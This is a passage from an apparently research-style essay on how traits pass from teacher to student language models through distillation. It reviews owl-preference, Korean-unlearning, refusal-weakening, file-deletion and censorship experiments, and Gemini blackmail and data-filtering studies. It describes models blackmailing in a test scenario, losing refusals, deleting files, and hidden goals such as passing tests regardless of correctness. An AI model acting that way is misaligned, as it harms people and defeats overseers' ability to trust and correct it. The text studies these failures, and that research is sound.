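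To use that evidence, a human reader would have to know how a love of owls changes this particular model's numbers. Training on the numbers can still push a student with the same starting weights as the teacher towards a love of owls, because changing the student's weights in that direction changes its numbers in much the same way.

### Why a shared start pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

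Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's weights after someone has planted the trait, where Δ is small. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs on the student's training inputs. The matrix J contains the derivatives of those outputs at θ₀, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on each output. The difference between the teacher's and student's outputs is then

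f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student minimises ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖², and the gradient of this loss at θ₀ is approximately −JᵀJΔ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if planting the trait left the teacher's outputs on these inputs unchanged, to a first approximation. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If Δ was a small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to the same approximation.

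A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, is enough to check this. Its owl score is 3a + b and its number score is a + 2b. A developer plants a liking for owls by moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, which gives the teacher a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so Δ = (0.3, 0.1). The student trains only on the number score, so J = (1, 2), JΔ = 0.5 and JᵀJΔ = (0.5, 1). The inner product of JᵀJΔ with Δ is 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.25, which equals 0.5² as expected. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the student to a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, where its number score is 0.5, the same as the teacher's.

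| Output | Formula | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number score | a + 2b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owl score | 3a + b | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wolf score | 4a − 3b | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The student acquired half of the teacher's fondness for owls without being trained on the owl score. The teacher had also become fonder of wolves as a side effect, but the student became less fond of them. The theorem guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but not on every trait.

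It also doesn't give the size of the effect. If the number score were a − 3b, the teacher's score would still be 0 and the student would learn nothing. Numbers and owls might also be connected differently in another model. If a student's owl score were 3a − 2b, the same training on numbers would lower it by 0.1.

The theorem cannot guarantee that a trait will transfer in real distillation, which takes thousands of steps, because J changes along the way. It also assumes that planting the trait changed the teacher's weights slightly, whereas the owl teacher kept its original weights and got its trait from a prompt. Experiments are needed to test whether traits transfer under these conditions.

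### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small digit classifier. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment 100 times to see what happens after the first training step (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

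The student never saw a handwritten digit or any of the teacher's digit outputs, but it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, and guessing would give about 10%. This result is more surprising than that of Hinton and colleagues, whose student recognised 3s it had never seen, because their student's soft targets included a probability for "3". Here the information passed through the hidden layers, which all 13 outputs share. Learning digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which changed its spare outputs. Learning to imitate those outputs then changed the student's hidden layers to match.

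At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, yet the student matched the teacher's spare outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore match those outputs equally well even if only one has learned the teacher's skill.

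Developers could use this as a defence only if they already knew which trait to remove. Kitkana and Arora also penalised the student when its spare outputs moved away from their original values. The penalty was strongest early in training, but accuracy was still 49.0%.

Training after distillation can also change the outcome. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, fine-tuned small language models on numbers from an owl-biased teacher or a neutral one, then trained both groups on the same further data. Across 42 ordinary continuations, the earlier owl numbers raised the preference for owls in 29 and lowered it in 13. Xu traced part of the delayed effect to the optimiser, which stores a running average of past gradients and keeps applying it after the owl data are gone. The continuations lasted only eight updates, so they are weak evidence of how a trait would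 fare in months of further training.

### What carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" caused in a model's activations, which is a single vector. Students acquired almost none of the trait when this vector was removed from the prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, but the trait did transfer when the vector was added to a teacher without the prompt. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing a bias in that layer, so a prompt that works this way resembles the small weight change in the theorem.

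The student learned a similar vector during training. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait. This is good evidence that the student and teacher share a mechanism, though that mechanism is only a constant shift.

The vector also helped to predict which traits would transfer. In one model, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly did not make the model name those animals, and students did not acquire a preference for them either. Students also learned random vectors with no recognisable meaning. Distillation apparently copies the shift in activations regardless of its effect, and the student acquires the trait only if that shift produces it.

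*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, identifies a small set of "divergence tokens" in the data, places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Excluding these tokens from the student's training mostly prevented the traits from transferring. Training a single early layer was enough for the student to acquire a trait, but small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the transfer.

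Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Most of these experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition whose capacity depends on its "rank". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, replied that the earlier study had used one learning rate for every rank and too little data. Feng obtained transfer at every rank, and when training all the weights, by using a suitable learning rate at each rank and up to a million examples.

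More distinct examples helped more than repetition. At high ranks, training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than training 40 times on 10,000. That fits the divergence-token account, since repeating an example adds no new places where the teachers would differ. Feng's results show that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but full fine-tuning needs far more data than the original experiments used.

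### Students that start from other weights

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers generated by a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a student based on the same model, but not those of a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The Nature version therefore limits the claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

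*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's bias into a particular pattern of numbers, and that shared starting weights are therefore necessary. That conclusion now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models whose training histories they could compare, and counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did. These are their results for the Pythia family, with students trained on numbers:

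| What student and teacher share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are well above chance. Traits also passed between models of different sizes and between Pythia and another family, OLMo. But the increases were usually small when the starting weights differed, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general use of language got worse.

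Part of the signal is in how often the teacher chooses particular numbers. Tang and colleagues generated lists by drawing each number independently at random, using only the frequencies of the biased teacher's first numbers. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers had removed most of the effect, so how much frequencies matter evidently varies between models.

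On-policy distillation transferred preferences between different models more easily. Although the students' own text never mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, preferences passed between models with different starting weights and training data, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. However, the training targets were the teacher's probabilities for every word it might have written, including animal names. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from one version of the loss sharply reduced transfer even within the same model, and nearly eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. A developer who inspects only the text would miss this signal, which is visible in the probabilities.

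*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) tested more precisely what the teacher and student digit classifiers need to share. The student had new random weights in its hidden layers but kept the teacher's output layers. With enough spare outputs, it still learned to classify digits from noise, even when it had a different architecture. Randomising the layer that produces the digit outputs reduced accuracy to chance. A student can rebuild much of the teacher's internal representation from outputs unrelated to the task, but it needs a compatible way of turning that representation into behaviour. Two language models that learned separately from similar text might be partly compatible in this way, which could explain the weak transfer between them.

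### How much of a safety flaw passes on

A favourite animal is harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the transfer of a trait that matters for safety. They weakened the tendency of two 7-billion-parameter models to refuse harmful requests by adding a vector to their activations at several strengths. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of the original model on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The measure of transfer is

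τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests to which the model gave an unsafe response. A value of 1 would mean that the student acquired the whole change.

| Strength of the change | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
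| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| τ for Llama-2 | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| τ for Qwen2.5 | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama's student stayed almost as safe as the control while its teacher's unsafe rate rose to 45%, then became much less safe when the teacher's rate rose much further. Qwen's student became less safe after a much smaller change in its teacher. The estimates are rough because there were only 100 requests, but the differences at the two greatest strengths are much larger than sampling error.

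It is less certain that this trait was hidden. A model less inclined to refuse may also give fewer warnings when it answers harmless questions, and a student could learn that habit from the wording of the answers. König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors either, so damaging the teacher in some other way might also have produced answers that weaken a student's refusals.

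Other traits transfer to very different degrees. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from below 0.2 percentage points to about 10. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) extended the method to agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* and found that unsafe behaviour, including a bias towards deleting files, can pass to a student through records of the teacher's actions.

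A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favourite colours and found that training a student on numbers from a teacher with one favourite colour often raised the student's preference for similar colours, sometimes by more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

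### Distilling a model that has stopped using its Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied machine unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. Standard methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues asked whether distillation would pass the suppressed ability on to the student.

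The researchers began with a case in which the student had perfect targets. They trained one 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another of the same design on only the English text. The English-only model was then the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly on both Korean and English text.

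The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual recovered its Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights learned Korean at about the same speed as its teacher, which had never seen the language. The two students had behaved almost identically before this test, so the difference must have come from what their weights retained.

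Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have a perfect teacher, because making one means filtering the training data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with three existing unlearning methods and distilled each result into a student with random weights. One method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible when predicting Korean text. Every student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and some were almost as slow as the model retrained on English alone.

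In a separate test, the researchers suppressed the model's multiplication and division while keeping its addition and subtraction. Distillation again made the suppressed skills harder to recover, but the benefit depended on the teacher. The best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The worst left 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher fell further short of full retraining.

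Lee and colleagues then varied how much of the teacher's weights the student kept. They started each student from

(1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise

and repaired the damage by distillation. Here α sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard and β scales the noise. Larger values of α made the suppressed ability harder to recover but required more training. At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant to relearning as full retraining on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On a larger model, it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, but cost nearly 5% on a test of general knowledge.

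The link with α is strong evidence that the starting weights preserve the hidden ability. It also shows that the teacher's outputs never contained the student's Korean in a form that a randomly initialized network could easily use.

### Shared weights and a goal the teacher never shows

Before distillation, the owl student has already learned about owls and has a vector that would produce a preference for them, so a slight shift is enough to give it the trait. The Korean student starts with random weights and has learned no Korean, and no small shift could supply a language. Its outputs also respond to weight changes differently from the teacher's, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

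Starting weights can give a student a trait or capability in two ways. The weights can already contain it, as the bilingual model's weights contained Korean, in which case distillation just fails to erase it. Or they can make the student sensitive to faint traces of it in the teacher's outputs, as in the owl experiment. Researchers could separate the two in language models by starting a student from the same random weights the bilingual teacher had before it learned any language. The digit student started from its teacher's initial random weights, and it acquired a skill that its training never displayed.

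Cohen and Hutter's argument implied that if the recordings leave out a teacher's misbehaviour, the student should behave better than the teacher, as long as the hidden disposition does not affect the teacher's ordinary outputs. These experiments show that it can affect them. Suppose a coding teacher wants tests to pass whether or not the software works, and its developer keeps only the honest repairs. The teacher's aim may still cause small irregularities in those repairs, and a student that acquired the same aim would predict them slightly better. The misaligned model whose student trained on correct, harmless reasoning is an example. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard when the student shares the teacher's base model.

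Using a student with unrelated weights should reduce the risk, especially when it trains only on sampled text. But the Korean result probably overstates the protection for goals. Learning a language takes a lot of information, while a goal such as "make the tests pass" may only redirect skills that the student has to learn anyway. Lee and colleagues' students also trained on Korean text, where the teacher's suppressed predictions showed them what not to do. Honest repairs contain no such correction, so if they fit both goals equally well, a student could learn the wrong one even if it inherits nothing from its teacher.

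A goal that the teacher pursues only under rare conditions may be harder to transmit. Blank and colleagues found that prompts transferred poorly when a single vector could not approximate them, and a single vector may not be enough to approximate "behave well until nobody is checking". Researchers could test this by planting a goal that appears only after a trigger, distilling the teacher on data without the trigger, and then presenting the trigger to students with the same starting weights as the teacher and to students with different ones.

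### Is a liking for owls an objective?

A student that names owls as its favourite animal has an objective only in the loose behavioural sense that Hubinger and colleagues apply even to a bottle cap. These experiments do not show that it searches for outputs that would serve owls, as an optimiser would. The Nature study acknowledges that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits and that more complex ones need further research.

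When Feng asked students for a short story, the teacher's animal appeared more often there too. But a vector that makes words about owls more likely would have this effect without giving the model a goal concerning owls. A preference for a letter in multiple-choice questions passes between models in a similar way, and few people would call that a goal.

The effect can also depend on details that should not matter to a model with a stable goal, such as the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without the prompt, it named them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

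A rate of harmful answers is more serious but no easier to interpret, because a student that answers a dangerous question may have lost its habit of refusing without wanting to cause harm. The agent that deletes files comes closer to pursuing a goal, because its trait is a choice of action with consequences. But it may only assign a higher probability to the delete command than to other commands.

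Researchers could test whether a student shares its teacher's goal by making the desired result harder to reach. For example, they could lock a file that the student would normally delete, but still allow it to be moved into a folder that the system empties each night. A student that merely favours the delete command would repeat it or move on. If the student instead looked for the indirect route, and ignored the folder when the file was already gone, it would be acting as though its goal were to remove the file. To test a preference for owls, researchers could have an agent allocate a conservation budget using maps and survey data that never mention the word "owl". If the agent funded the owls' habitat, and changed its choice when new data showed that the owls had moved, the teacher would have passed on something much closer to a goal than a favourite word.

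## Traits passed between production models

In the experiments with owls and Korean, researchers created the trait or gap they studied. Commercial models have traits that nobody deliberately created, and these may pass to new models trained on their answers. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) called the resulting unplanned changes "passive inheritance" and measured them in student models' social biases, writing style and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

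The most detailed study of such a case is *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in June 2026. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns to behave as an assistant by imitating example answers. If another model wrote the answers, the process is called hard distillation.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared two production versions of Gemini, Google's main family of models, with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production versions behaved much like these on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning seemed to have little effect on safety behavior, at least for Gemini. A developer who wanted to remove a bad trait might therefore delete the fine-tuning examples that display it. The team later found that this often works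 surprisingly poorly and set out to learn why.

### Swapping answers between two training pipelines

The researchers studied three traits that Gemini had after fine-tuning and other models lacked. Another language model graded the responses in each test.

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Tell the model repeatedly that it is wrong | Average intensity of emotion, from 0 to 10 |
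| Doubt about the date | Ask for summaries of documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | Give the model a contrived office scenario | Share of responses in which it blackmails someone |

In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and finds evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage.

A fine-tuning pipeline has three parts: a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a set of answers. The researchers compared the pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash, which produced all three traits, with the one for Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of them. They then swapped parts between the two. The method resembles the activation patching used on chess networks, but it replaces training answers instead of activations.

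The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained a copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each of four sets of answers. The first set was the answers already in Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Since the student and the prompts stayed the same, any difference between the results had to come from the answers.

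Blackmail and doubt about the date both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared when Olmo wrote them. Students of Kimi and GLM also scored higher or lower roughly as their teachers did. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model answered them, so something about Gemini's original prompts, or its answers to them, was apparently responsible.

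The students consistently doubted the date less often than their teachers did but committed blackmail more often. Google DeepMind took this as evidence against any account in which a student acquires whatever traits its teacher has. Krueger's worry about missing limits suggests one explanation for the extra blackmail. The 10,000 answers may have passed on the tendency behind it but not whatever restrained the teacher, since few of them would have involved a comparable situation.

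### Why replacing answers works and deleting them does not

When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The results for blackmail were noisier, but a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce it.

They then looked for particular prompts that mattered more than their number would suggest. For doubt about the date, they selected the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. Both sets gave the same pattern:

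| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Replacing the right 5% or 7% of the answers removed the trait. If every answer contributed equally, replacing that many would have removed only about 5% or 7% of it. Deleting the prompts for those same answers had almost no effect.

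The difference makes sense because the loss measures only the student's predictions on the training data. Deleting the role-play prompts removes the examples that best distinguish a student that role-plays as Gemini does from one that does not, so the student's behaviour in role-play depends on its inductive bias, as in the game with the coin. The other 9,460 answers still come from Gemini, and if they favour a Gemini-like assistant even slightly, the student will tend to behave like one in role-play too. Replacing the answers instead gives the student 540 examples in which role-playing like Gemini leads to a bad prediction.

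A developer can therefore filter out every visible example of a trait and still get a model that has it. To remove the trait, the developer needs good answers to the relevant prompts, and has to know which prompts those are. The relevant prompts were fairly obvious for dates, but few people would have guessed that role-play mattered for blackmail.

Deletion can work when a trait comes from a distinct part of the data. In another group's test, a model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model judge chose 6,000 examples to delete, nearly all of them risky advice, and the rate fell to zero. On Olmo's broad fine-tuning data, the group's methods generally did no better than random deletion. The main exception was refusing requests. Many of the other behaviours, such as presenting both sides of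 an issue, also appeared in models trained only on coding examples. The models could probably already produce these behaviours before fine-tuning, and almost any assistant-like data could bring them out.

### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Several involve the idea that a model learns many characters, or "personas", in pretraining and that fine-tuning selects the one most consistent with the example answers.

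| Explanation | After the swaps, for blackmail and doubt about the date |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Weakened |
| The data identify the assistant as Gemini, and the student adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened |
| The student infers what kind of assistant would write such answers, and that kind has the trait | Still possible |
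| The prompts do not cover the test situation, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Weakened |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Weakened |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Contradicted |

The last three explanations cannot account for traits that appeared or disappeared depending on the answers, because the student and the prompts were the same in every run. They could still explain negative emotion, which did not depend on the teacher. Even after training on Olmo's data, the Gemini student showed more negative emotion than Olmo, so Gemini's pretraining may contribute to that trait.

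One reason to doubt subliminal learning is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, so the theorem about shared initialisation does not apply. This is good evidence but not decisive, because Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different starting weights, and two models from one company may share enough training data to be "behaviourally matched". A stronger reason is that the important answers shared a recognisable subject, dates. Faint statistical traces spread over all 10,000 answers would not obviously be concentrated in the ones that mention dates.

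The researchers also argue that a single "Gemini-ness" variable could not easily explain why three traits responded so differently to the same changes. A separate experiment shows that a student can pick up a teacher's identity from style alone. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes training the pretrained Olmo 3 32B on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, with all model and laboratory names removed. After training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Olmo identified itself as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Rewriting the answers in "caveman" language removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested that way, so those models had mostly been responding to style.

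But learning to identify as Claude did not give a model Claude's views. A large Qwen model that learned to call itself Claude in 40.3% of answers still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude called the island's status contested. Adopting a teacher's identity is therefore not enough to acquire its other traits, though the experiment used one training run per condition and only 20 political questions.

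Two explanations remain. The trained model may generalise from mild examples of a trait, or it may infer what kind of assistant wrote the answers. These are hard to separate because a mild example of a trait is also evidence about the assistant that wrote it. According to Google DeepMind, the smooth effect of random mixing slightly favours the second explanation, but the effect would also be smooth under any explanation in which many answers each contribute a little.

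### Blackmail as role-play

In Google DeepMind's interpretation, Gemini often commits blackmail because it tends to role-play, and a student that acquires this tendency also learns to blackmail. A model that treats the office scenario as a thriller may send the threatening email because that is what would happen next in the story.

If so, the blackmail is poor evidence of an inherited goal, because a student that chose blackmail to influence the company would send the same email as one playing a part. To tell the two apart, a researcher could change the scenario so that the person with the secret no longer has any say in the decision. A threat would then achieve nothing, so a student pursuing an outcome should drop it and look for whoever is now in charge, while one playing a part might send it anyway.

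The role-play account also doesn't fully explain the team's other results. Almost every set of prompts the researchers tried affected the blackmail rate, including a set of 89 prompts, taken from a safety dataset, that at least one of the models had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers for those 89, less than 1% of the data, was enough to raise it. Safety datasets often contain requests disguised as fiction, so some of the 89 may also involve role-play. But several tendencies may lead to blackmail, and role-play may only be the easiest to recognise.

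Olmo's reasoning almost never mentioned that blackmail was possible, so it may have avoided blackmail because it lacked the ability to notice the opportunity, rather than because it declined it. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to act on it once it had. Olmo's answers evidently made the student less inclined to blackmail even when it saw the opportunity.

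That inclination matters even if it comes from role-play, because an agent with access to a real email account can harm people whether or not it is playing a character.

### The same experiments on open models

An independent researcher repeated the work with open-weight models, using 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection. The teacher and student in each pair came from different model families, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

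For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already gone through chat training.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with the 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with Qwen's answers to those 844 | 8.7% |

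Replacing 4.2% of the answers removed about four-fifths of the increase, while deleting them removed none of it. The central result therefore holds outside Google's own pipeline, but not for every student. A pretrained Qwen model that the researcher trained on Gemma's answers engaged with the scenario but blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

The transfer to Nemotron appeared almost entirely in a version of the scenario where the model was told to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's plans. The student had become more willing to use blackmail for a goal given in the prompt, rather than for one of its own, which is closer to inheriting a lack of scruples than a goal.

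Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a pretrained Qwen model, in a much milder form. A student trained without the 1,011 answers that a grader considered even slightly negative still had an average negativity score of 0.68 out of 10. With a stricter filter that deleted 1,988 answers, the score was 0.63. Both students were more negative than one taught by a Llama model, so the teacher clearly mattered here, though it hardly did in the Gemini experiment. Gemma 3 is unusually prone to expressing distress, which may have made the effect easier to detect. Removing every answer that named Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but made it no less negative, which is further evidence that the teacher's name does not explain the effect.

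Doubt about the date has been harder to reproduce. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's study reported that, in a quick test, Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt than Qwen. The independent researcher's test of 64 documents detected no doubt in any model, not even Gemini 3 Flash, so it was probably too weak to be informative.

### Does censorship pass to students?

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain political facts, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Many companies elsewhere want to distil those models, so it matters whether the resulting models inherit the censorship.

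In an independent replication, the student model picked up its teacher's tendency to deny documented facts. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of 90 sensitive questions. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to general prompts. The researcher had already removed the answers that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China, but these were only 4 of the 20,000.

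Adding 660 prompts about China raised the denial rate to 48% when the answers came from Qwen and lowered it to about 5% when they came from an honest model. Early follow-up work suggests that some of the transfer may come from answers about politics in general, which the classifier would have missed. The 1% baseline may also exaggerate the change, because a model with no assistant training often fails to answer the question.

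How much censorship DeepSeek's own student models show depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and found that the six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student had the lowest rate. Yet *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that this same student refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, often after cutting its reasoning short. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports a censorship score of 80.53 on Chinese topics for this student, against 0.2 for Perplexity's own uncensored version.

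These results are less contradictory than they look, because *R1dacted* counted refusals and template-like answers, while Perplexity also counted answers its judges considered overly sanitised. A student could stop using R1's stock phrases and still give R1's version of events. The two tests also used different prompts, and Perplexity was promoting a competing model.

Direct examples, by contrast, transfer censorship efficiently. *R1dacted* added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the result. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and performed about as well as before on mathematics and science. It also began to censor Chinese topics that the examples had not mentioned.

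In July 2026, a company called CTGT reported a case in which nothing transferred. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. They tested it on pairs of similar questions, only one of which concerned China. For example, one pair asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. These are the results for the 76 pairs on core political topics:

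| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Student taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| Student taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

The matched questions are a strength because they separate reluctance about China from reluctance about painful subjects in general. The result is credible but narrow. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, described the training under the username cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. When the student made a mistake, the researchers inserted a hint at that point and trained the student on the next 100 tokens of the corrected reasoning. A commenter quoted the company's report as giving 176 such examples. At 100 tokens each, that is 17,600 tokens about finance, whereas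 the students in the replication trained on 20,000 full answers on topics ranging from coding to conversation.

Several commenters objected that nobody should expect censorship to pass through so little data on an unrelated subject. A defender replied that the study was meant to test whether it could. But the student that learned from its own corrected reasoning did as well on financial problems as the one taught by DeepSeek, so the training may have passed on very little that was specific to DeepSeek, whether skill or censorship.

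CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which avoid anything derived from a Chinese model for fear of inherited censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* reports that CTGT does not use Chinese models in the models it sells. It also notes that the study covers a single pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The study is mildly reassuring for a bank that wants a small amount of help with arithmetic from a Chinese model, but it provides little evidence about a general assistant trained on the same teacher's answers.

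### What the models' behaviour cannot reveal

Researchers who can only observe finished models face a harder problem than any of these groups did, because models can share a habit without distillation. A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence. Kimi K3 sometimes says it is Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, sometimes says it is DeepSeek. Even before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 32B claimed to be a GPT model in a quarter of its answers. Statistical tests can identify a student's teacher from its outputs with high accuracy in controlled cases, but identifying the teacher does not show which of the student's traits came from it.

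Swapping answers solves much of this problem because the experimenter controls what the student trains on. It shows that a teacher's answers changed the student's behaviour, but not how the student produces that behaviour. None of these studies intervened on the students' activations to compare them with their teachers', so they offer no evidence that the students use the same mechanisms as their teachers.

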